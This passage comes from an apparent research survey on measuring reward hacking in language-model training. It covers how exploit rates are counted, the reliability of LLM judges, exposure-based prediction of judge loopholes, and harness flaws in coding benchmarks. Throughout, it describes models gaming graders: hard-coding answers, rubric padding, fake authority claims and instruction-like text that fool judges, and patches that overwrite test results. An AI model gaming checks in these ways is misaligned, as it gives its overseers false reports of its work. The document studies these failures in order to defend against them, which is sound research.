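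The designers tested 12 models on 21 games, in trajectories of three consecutive games with shared memory. On average, the models used the solution file in 12.7% of trajectories, the bug in 34.8%, the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and the altered text in 3.8%. A model's rate on one exploit did not reliably predict its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories and the solution file in 10%, while GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug in 28%. A single planted exploit is therefore too narrow to measure a general habit of cheating. Cheating also became more common as the games got harder, so the source and target tasks should be about equally difficult for the model.

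The rule flags an agent that reads the solution file even if it then loses the game, so the measure is closer to an attempt rate than a success rate. The designers acknowledge that an agent might open the file out of curiosity and that a weak model might trigger the bug by accident. The code detects only the exploits they planted.

All the games use the same mock file system, which also complicates a transfer experiment. If a model that learned to look for solution files in one game does so in another, the familiar file system may be the reason. A crossed version of the experiment would need a second wrapper with different tools and a different layout.

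### Choosing the denominator

Even after the exploits have been identified, their rate depends on the denominator the experimenter chooses. Suppose a trained model produces 1,000 outputs in each of two target environments, one easy and one hard, and no buggy programs earn reward by chance.

| | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted exploits | 150 | 90 |
| Rewarded exploits | 100 | 60 |
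| Rewarded honest solutions | 700 | 60 |
| Attempt rate | 15% | 9% |
| Success rate | 10% | 6% |
| Exploits as a share of rewarded outputs | 12.5% | 50% |

The model tries to cheat, and succeeds, more often in the easy target than in the hard one. Exploits still make up a much larger share of rewarded outputs in the hard target, but only because the model can solve few of its tasks honestly.

Khalifa and colleagues include only rewarded outputs in the denominator. Otherwise, they argue, a model that failed every visible test would have an exploit rate of zero without having shown any resistance to cheating. That is a fair objection to the success rate, but the attempt rate addresses it better because it also counts failed exploits. In *EvilGenie*, at least two of the three clear exploits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues conclude that studies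 meant to capture every exploit can't start by filtering out outputs that fail the tests.

The share of rewarded outputs is more useful for predicting what further training will reinforce. If a study publishes the counts in the first three rows and the total number of outputs, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

Inactive runs cause a similar problem. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest exploit rate of seven agents, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%. The saved records don't show whether the model made little effort or its provider returned empty responses.

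The hack rate also depends on the unit of counting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* counts a three-game trajectory as a hack if the agent cheats in any of its games. If the agent had a 10% chance of cheating in each game and the games were independent, the trajectory rate would be 27%. But the games are not independent. In a separate experiment with longer trajectories, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A rate per trajectory therefore can't be converted into a rate per game without the underlying records.

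Studies also differ in what they count as cheating. Claude Code hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the sound problems in *EvilGenie* and submitted partial heuristics on another 20.7%. Counting the heuristics as cheating would make its rate about 11 times as high.

### The measuring judge as a shared component

Many studies use a language-model judge for part of the count, often to tell a deliberate exploit from a bug. If the same judge also supplies the reward, an exploit that fools it during training is likely to go uncounted, so the exploit seems to disappear where the graders overlap most. *Steering RL Training* reports examples of a model learning to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch cheating during training, and a count by those monitors would probably have missed these exploits.

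Even a judge that wasn't used in training can distort a comparison. Suppose a model attempts an exploit in half its outputs in each of two cells. If the judge detects 90% of the attempts in one cell and 60% in the other, the measured rates will be 45% and 30%, a difference of 15 points.

A judge's accuracy can also change as the model trains. On a set of coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 80% of one model's outputs before training and 96% after reinforcement learning. Subtracting the untrained model's rate won't cancel an error that changes with training, so the judge needs checking in every cell, on both the trained and the untrained model.

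Adding a second judge is a common safeguard. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.872, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a family that included none of the tested agents, agreed with the other two on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs. Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that the first two judges favored agents from their own families.

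The main result therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge. But the two main judges worked from the same instructions and the same file of evidence, which included the held-out scores, so an error in the instructions or the file could mislead both. Agreement was 97.6% in one environment but 86.4% in another, where the data contained nothing to learn and the judges had to decide how much of a good score was luck.

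The researchers also collected 31 human labels, deliberately concentrating on difficult runs. After they set aside the unclear cases, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human on 19. The judges, which came from two different companies, agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but the human gave the opposite answer on five of those 23, so agreement between judges does not guarantee that they are right.

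The sample can't show how often the judges are wrong across all 1,258 runs because Prasad and colleagues chose hard cases. The judges' overall accuracy is probably well above the 78% match rate. Even if the 23 cases were drawn at random from the difficult runs, the 95% interval for the match rate on those runs would be about 58% to 90%.

The sample also doesn't show why the judges were often wrong on the same cases. Each judge was wrong on 6 of the 25 cases, so if their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 1.4 cases, but both were wrong on 5. The judges may share a weakness, or some cases in the sample may be hard for any judge.

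A random sample gives a better estimate of accuracy. Hu and colleagues at Meta had three judges examine 491 confirmed exploits and decide whether the model's written reasoning had hidden or disguised the cheating. Any two judges agreed on 93% to 97% of cases. On a random sample of 150, the judges agreed with a human annotator on 87% to 93%. All three found concealment more often than the human did (30% to 35%, compared with 24%). A majority vote would not remove an error that all the judges make in the same direction.

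Human labels aren't always a reliable gold standard either. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared judges with two human annotators on samples of 15 items. The categories hardest for the judge were also hardest for the annotators, whose agreement with each other was low (κ of 0.33 and 0.44). In such cases, a disagreement between the judge and one annotator may reflect an unclear definition of the exploit, which a second annotator would help reveal.

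Human review should also include outputs that no judge has flagged. Gabor and colleagues reviewed every case that any of their detectors had flagged, but only spot-checked the rest. This measures false alarms well, but an exploit that every detector overlooks is unlikely to reach a reviewer. A random sample of unflagged outputs from each cell would give an upper limit on the number missed. If reviewers find no exploits in 100 such outputs, the true rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

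## Changing the judge while the task stays the same

The judge is the easiest grading component to replace, because a second judge can score a model's saved outputs using the same prompts and rubric. Any difference in reward then comes from differences in what the two judges accept. Most evidence on shared grading flaws comes from experiments like this.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

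Eisenstein and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 with their 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. For each online post, one reward model picked one of 64 summaries, and the table gives the average scores of those picks. These reward models were the largest in the study, with 3 billion parameters. A 1-point difference means the scorer's estimated odds that a human would prefer the higher-scoring summary are about 2.7 to 1.

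| Scorer | Score of the pick | Gain over a random summary |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that made the pick | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Part of this drop is unavoidable because picking the highest of 64 noisy scores favors those inflated by noise, even if the scorer has no systematic flaw. But reward models from the scorer's pretraining run scored the pick 0.28 points higher than the others did, which would not happen if the noise were specific to each model. About half of the 0.53-point drop therefore reflects preferences that the reward models acquired in pretraining and kept through fine-tuning.

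About 76% of the gain also appeared in the scores of reward models from other pretraining runs, whether the summary was picked from 2 candidates or 64. Picking from more candidates from a fixed source of outputs widened the gap in points between the scorers, but did not increase the share of the gain specific to one scorer.

Reinforcement learning had a different effect because it changes the outputs. While training a summarizer with one of the reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five new summaries per post and measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on the summaries' ranking. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run.

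Falling agreement is useful to an experimenter because a second reward model can then expose what the first one missed. However, the study found five changes in the outputs that the reward models jointly encouraged. After training for helpfulness with three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality made summaries about twice as long and doubled the length of the text copied from the post. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds prevented none of these changes.

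The five reward models had different seeds but the same architecture, pretraining corpus and fine-tuning data, so they had probably learned the same associations and applied them in the same way to unfamiliar outputs. The judge used to measure over-optimization can have the same problem. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data detected less over-optimization than PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data.

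These reward models were far smaller than current judges and gave scores without reasoning, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the later studies found the same mixture of private and shared errors.

### Two training judges and one panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made the comparison with modern judges in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, using the same training settings for all four runs.

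A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers using the same rubrics and grading instructions. The panel's models come from three companies, but the panel is not fully independent of the training judges, because GPT-5.4 and both training judges are OpenAI models. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

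To follow cheating over time, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and asked what fraction of the newly earned credit was undeserved:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions. For each criterion, w is its weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. For example, if the training judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points, and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

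| Field | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave almost the same result with the weak judge in medicine. Both began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the pattern was not limited to a small model.

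The rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise either because the model finds more exploits or because it runs out of real improvements. The weak-judge run in medicine shows signs of both. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

The same rise and decline appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. The late decline therefore does not depend on the panel's strictness or on the training rubrics.

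Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the exploitation rate conservative, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out. If an answer fools both the training judge and GPT-5.4, the formula treats the credit as deserved. By design, the rate counts only the training judge's errors that none of the three panel judges shares.

Even the judge-specific part is uncertain for the strong judge, because some of the 15% to 28% may be mistakes by the panel. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, gpt-oss-120b and each panel member scored about 80 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

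#### Seven times the errors, in the same proportions

Over all of training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one. The gap was smaller on the untrained model's answers, where the weak judge's rate of undeserved credit was about twice the strong judge's on medical criteria (10.3% against 4.8%) and about four times on scientific ones (19.8% against 5.5%). The comparison is rough because the figures for the untrained model count disagreements with the panel's majority, while those for training count disagreements with all its members. Still, it suggests that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers greatly understates how often it will err once a model trains against it.

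The errors also fell into three categories in almost the same proportions for both judges. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

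That may be right, but the matching proportions could have other causes. Both judges come from the same developer and worked through the same rubrics, which gave them the same opportunities for each kind of mistake. GPT-5.4 also explained every error in one sentence, under instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller version of the model sorted the explanations into categories. This process could hide real differences between the judges.

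Two judges can make the same kinds of mistakes on different answers. Each could make 36% of its errors on compound criteria without ever misjudging an answer that the other misjudged, and replacing one with the other would then still expose every error. The finding supports a shared type of weakness, but it does not show that an exploit learned against one judge would work on the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how much less probable the same answers were when it couldn't. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In each run the measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it stopped improving at about the same time as that score. The method avoids errors in applying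 the rubric, but it assumes the rubric is correct.

### A shared rubric as a shared flaw

To check the rubrics, the researchers had the panel of three judge models compare the trained and untrained models' answers, with and without the rubric. They did this for the medical run with the strong judge, in which the panel had found relatively little exploitation. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

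In the comparison without the rubric, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness on a seven-point scale. They lost 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes.

The rubrics seem to have encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and under 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted material. The easiest way to score well was to write more, and answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench questions, where 22.5% of the rubric weight depends on avoiding unwanted content, the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training with rebalanced rubrics.

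The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either. Its judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That wording may explain some of the reversal, so the two percentages are best read as the results of two sets of grading instructions, one of which gives much more weight to brevity and accuracy. Even so, a medical answer with more false statements is worse by almost any standard, and the rubric score didn't reflect that.

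Changing the judge model cannot reveal omissions in the rubric. A panel that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly will still reward the padding that the training judge rewarded. If two environments share a rubric, an exploit of its omissions should earn reward in both, whichever models do the judging.

Separate rubrics can also come from the same source. Mahmoud and colleagues took theirs from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. Each question had its own criteria, but the preference for added content appeared throughout the collection. An environment builder who uses one such source for law, medicine and science would have thousands of different rubrics with the same bias.

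### Exposure: which flaw a model finds

A judge may have many flaws, and a model usually learns to exploit only a few. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether those few can be predicted before training. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. The researchers looked at 14 families of worthless answers, including stray punctuation, introductory phrases with no reasoning after them, bare assertions of correctness and fake system messages.

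A pattern can earn reward only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

In one run, the model produced 256 outputs per step. At the start, 2.13% of them contained an unsupported claim of authority, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 accepted outputs per step. Another 0.59% contained an explanation with no substance, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the claim of authority first, even though the judge accepted empty explanations at a higher rate.

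Replacing the judge before training changes only the acceptance rates in this formula. Suppose a new judge accepts the claim of authority 10% of the time and the empty explanation still 90%. The exposures become about 0.5 and 1.4, so the model would probably learn the empty explanation first, a different habit than under the original judge, even though its starting tendencies are the same.

Replacing the judge *after* training is a different experiment. The original judge's rewards have already made one pattern common, and the new judge determines only how often that pattern is rewarded. Further training against the new judge would start from unusually high rates of the old pattern, so even a judge with a low false-positive rate might reward it often.

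#### The test in 36 runs

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely produced these patterns by itself, with only 19 of its 174,760 answers falling into any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers and replaced some of them with the patterns, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated these rates across three starting models so that each pattern appeared at every rate. The judges' false-positive rates stayed the same, so how often a pattern appeared varied independently of how often the judges accepted it.

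The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs used four of the judges, on hard and easy problems. Nine runs tested the other three, which the researchers had held out, and three control runs started from a model without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

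This happened in 12 runs. The pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs each had their own starting model and only two planted patterns. The researchers chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure had either a lower false-positive rate or a lower frequency than the other. In all six runs, the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

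False-positive rates alone were more useful for predicting *whether* a pattern would be exploited at any point in a run. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs, the exploited one had the higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time. It had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher frequency 85% of the time. These numbers depend on the range of conditions in the experiment, which included one judge that accepted almost nothing and others that accepted some patterns on most problems. With more similar judges, the model's own tendencies would probably matter more.

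The judge also mattered more as training continued. In six runs, including some of the follow-up runs, the model exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A frequent pattern with moderate acceptance may emerge early, but a rarer pattern with higher acceptance can displace it if the model still produces the rarer one. An audit of exposure at the start of training therefore predicts the first exploit better than the final one.

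#### Two judges with the same starting models

Two of the seven judges are especially useful to compare because one was fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted two of the most important patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted them on 13% and 37%. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting models against each judge on hard problems. All three learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, but only one learned to exploit the original.

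The verifier was also more accurate on the model's ordinary answers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 compared with 0.933 for the other judge. A developer who chose the judge by accuracy would have picked the one that models exploited more often. The result also shows that judges with a common origin can have very different flaws, so a common origin is a reason to test for shared errors but doesn't prove they exist.

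However, the comparison changed the judge's prompt as well as the model weights. The verifier's prompt included the mathematics problem, and the original judge's prompt did not. Other experiments have found that including the problem can greatly change a judge's false-positive rate, so the prompt may explain some of the difference between three exploited runs and one.

In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a judge. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the winner did not change. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, and another pattern took its place, appearing only 10 steps later than the original winner had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs. Patching a judge against one exploit may delay exploitation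 only briefly if the next pattern has nearly the same exposure.

#### Why the same flaw is not always exploited

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. In 7 of 12 pairs with the same judge and starting model, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted the worthless patterns equally often on both, but honest success was rarer on hard problems. Under GRPO, a reward has more influence when most of the group is unsuccessful, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much effect per reward on hard problems as on easy ones.

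A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group, so strictness towards ordinary answers can matter as well as leniency towards exploits. In one of the runs with a blocked pattern, the judge accepted the pattern predicted to win 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the model's ordinary outputs, and the pattern never spread. Replacing a judge changes both acceptance rates, so comparing only the judges' false-positive rates leaves out how strictly each one treats ordinary answers.

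In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the judge's flaw constant and changed the task instead. They added a fixed bonus to the score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either instruction-following or healthcare questions. The model learned to exploit bonuses for certain words and for self-praise in both domains. But it exploited a bonus for blessing phrases only on healthcare questions, and a bonus for a particular format only on instruction-following.

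The researchers suggest that the unexploited features were too rare in those domains for the model to discover them in time. That agrees with the exposure formula, in which a generous judge makes no difference if the model almost never produces the pattern. With only one run per combination, some of the differences could be due to chance. Even so, an exploit's failure to appear in a second environment is weak evidence that the judge there is sound, because the model may not have found the flaw.

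### Exploits that work on unfamiliar judges

The clearest case of an exploit crossing from one judge to another comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained several models against each small judge and had the reference judge score the results.

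Models trained against the judges without reasoning eventually received top scores from them but low scores from the reference judge, so these exploits were specific to the small judges. For models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores kept rising under both the training judge and the reference judge. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models had learned to exploit the reference judge too, by combining unjustified refusals, text that imitated instructions and praise for their own answers.

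One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was then tested on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The prompts, the judge and the form of judging all differed from those used in training. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above several much stronger models, and 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It had learned similar tricks, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements invented in its answers as if the user had set them.

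The exploit apparently carried over to the reference judge because of how the small judge was trained. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges using only the reference judge's scores, without its written reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference judge almost as well as before (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but models trained against it fooled only the small judge. A judge without reasoning reached 89.7 using rubrics from the reference judge, and exploits of that judge did not carry over either.

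Agreement between judges on ordinary answers thus did not reliably predict whether an exploit would transfer. Training a judge on another judge's reasoning seems to have passed on weaknesses that comparing their scores did not detect. In the crossed design, a judge distilled from another should count as related to it, even if its weights and prompt are new.

This explanation covers the reference judge but not GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses through their data or training methods, or the exploit may work on language-model judges in general. Testing the same outputs with Gemini 2.5, a Google model that the benchmark also offers as a judge, would have helped to separate these two explanations. Models based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 didn't reach the same level as the Llama model with the same training judges,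 which again suggests that the outcome depends on the model's tendencies as well as the judge's flaws.

#### Trivial answers and many judges

Some exploits can be discovered without training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying them after a training run collapsed into short introductory phrases that the judge kept marking as correct. They gave 12 judges the correct answer for comparison and tested them on ten trivial answers, each of which was punctuation, a blank space or a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted the trivial answers, averaged over all ten.

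| Judge | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Harder school mathematics (MATH) | Competition problems (AIME) | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Judges from different companies accepted the same worthless answers, so a model that learned one of them against Llama-3-70B would probably earn some reward from any judge in the table, though how often would range from almost never to nearly every time. The judges' relative strictness also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 was much stricter than o1 on school arithmetic but much more lenient on competition problems. A false-positive rate measured in one environment may therefore not apply in another, even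 with the same judge and exploit.

Larger judges and repeated votes gave little protection. Among Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer trivial answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. Having the 7-billion-parameter judge reason step by step and vote five times raised its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Targeted training worked much better. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences to the training data for a judge of the same size, its rate fell to 0.1%.

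Changing the prompt could have as large an effect as changing the model. When the prompt gave Qwen2.5-72B only the reference answer and the response, without the question, its false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. So two environments that use different judge models with the same prompt template may share an important part of the flaw.

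Even leaving the question out of the judge's prompt does not guarantee safety. With Zhao and colleagues' version of such a prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted each trivial answer on at most 22.2% of MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question, but used different wording and a different set of mathematics problems, and the same judge accepted one of the same introductory phrases 86% of the time. Safety figures for a judge need to name the exact prompt and tasks as well as the model.

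Newer judges have fewer of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one trivial answer on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Both used the prompt without the question, which may explain some of the improvement. The test also covered only patterns that researchers already knew about, and the newer judges' developers may have known about them too. It cannot rule out exploits like those that Liu and colleagues' models found through long training.

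### How much is specific to one judge

The best available estimate comes from comparing Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, in which judges without a rubric rated overall quality. In medicine, training against the weak judge lowered quality by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale, while training against the strong judge lowered it by 0.95, a 58% smaller loss. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points, so the loss with the strong judge was 81% smaller.

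On this evidence, more than half of the harm from a weak judge was specific to that judge. Each condition had only one training run, so either percentage could change considerably if the experiment were repeated. The remaining harm isn't all due to the rubric, because the strong judge makes mistakes too.

The proportion of exploitation that a judge swap exposes should fall as judges improve. A weak judge makes many errors that other judges don't, and a swap exposes most of them. With a strong judge, more of the remaining exploitation comes from the rubric, the prompt or weaknesses common to language models, and a second strong judge is likely to miss the same exploits. A small drop in score after a swap can therefore mean either that there was little exploitation to find or that the same exploits work on both judges.

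For the crossed design, an independent judge should therefore differ in its developer, prompt and rubric as well as its model name. Ideally, the experimenter would change these one at a time, since changing them all at once shows the grader's total effect but not which part to repair. Liu and colleagues' results suggest checking the judge's training history too.

These experiments mostly measured what judges accept, and few recorded what a trained model tried on different tasks. Two exceptions are the Arena-Hard test and the HealthBench test by Mahmoud and colleagues. On HealthBench, their medical model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters during training. The tendency to write more therefore carried over to new questions with different rubrics, but the subject was still medicine.

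## Changing or repairing the test harness

A test harness runs the code a model writes, while a judge only reads it. If that code can change how the harness records results, the model can earn full reward without passing a single test. Because all the tasks share the harness, one such exploit can work on almost every task. Tests that miss a bug in one task don't affect the others, which is why *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checks tests task by task.

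### One exploit for a whole benchmark

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and grades the patch it submits. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests in the same container, then accepts whatever results come out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that code from the patch runs alongside the tests and can alter their results. One small patch of this kind passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing a bug. More thorough tests would not have stopped it, because it overwrote their results.

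The same researchers built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent maps the evaluation code, lists its flaws, then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and desktop use. On nine of them, its exploits passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, they passed a third.

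Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The many task-specific flaws barely changed the share of tasks that could be exploited, while one flaw in the harness could raise it close to 100%. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a grader is.

BenchJack's agent could read the evaluation code and was told to exploit it, so these results show what the graders accept. A model in training might never find the same exploits, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using them in ordinary evaluations. They do cite a real case of a related flaw, in which about a quarter of IQuest-Coder-V1's correct answers on SWE-bench were fixes copied from the repository's own history.

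### Shared code or the same mistake

The researchers sorted the flaws into eight classes. The table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main flaw, meaning one that directly enabled the exploit. Some benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
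| The grader executes text that the agent supplies | 2 |
| Text matching is too loose | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| The judge follows instructions hidden in an answer | 0 |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | 0 |

The counts are approximate because the classes overlap. For example, the paper lists SWE-bench Verified under altered output in its summary but also uses it as an example of a shared environment. Counting contributing flaws as well as main ones raises the numbers to five benchmarks that left reference answers within the agent's reach and seven that gave the agent excessive permissions.

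Some of this repetition comes from shared code. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both run on Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, and on both, BenchJack's exploit forged the reward that Harbor reads. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that each task's test script writes its reward to a file in a standard location. Two teams can therefore write different tests and still share the step that an exploit targets. Harbor is a rebuilt version of the harness for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its developers designed it for both evaluation and reinforcement learning, according to the release announcement from Terminal-Bench (2025). A developer might therefore train a model on one set of Harbor tasks and test it on another, using the same harness for both.

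Other flaws recur in graders that share no scoring code. The separate programs that grade database queries in AgentBench, network management in NetArena and desktop work in OSWorld all execute text that the agent controls, which looks like the same design mistake made three times. An exploit written for one of these graders would not work unchanged on the others, although a model that had learned the general idea might adapt it.

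A third possibility is that separately written harnesses share an underlying tool. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have different scoring scripts, but both run Python tasks with the same testing framework. After a repair to SWE-bench Pro, BenchJack's new exploit relied on that framework. It passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks and none of the 465 tasks in other languages, though all of them used the same harness. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the repair had also blocked an earlier exploit for one of the other languages. Still, it shows that a list of harnesses can omit the component an exploit depends on.

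These cases suggest adding a condition to the crossed design in which two harnesses have separate code but the same class of flaw. This condition falls between a shared harness and an unrelated one. If a model exploits only the harness it trained on, it has probably learned a particular technique. If it exploits both, that would suggest it has learned something more general.

### Repairs that hold and repairs that move the exploit

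Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The original exploits then failed on almost all of them, so a developer who retested only those exploits would have concluded that the repairs had worked. The results were much worse when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before the repair | Tasks exploited after the repair, with a new search |
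|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

The researchers found that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the results come from a process, user account or container that the agent doesn't control. FrontierSWE, NetArena, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench lack this separation, and at least 69% of their tasks remained open to exploits. Separation wasn't enough for MLE-bench, where the repair moved the private answers out of the agent's container but the agent could still reconstruct them from public data. For the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table, further rounds of attack and repair brought the rate below 10%, and OSWorld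 and WebArena reached zero within three rounds.

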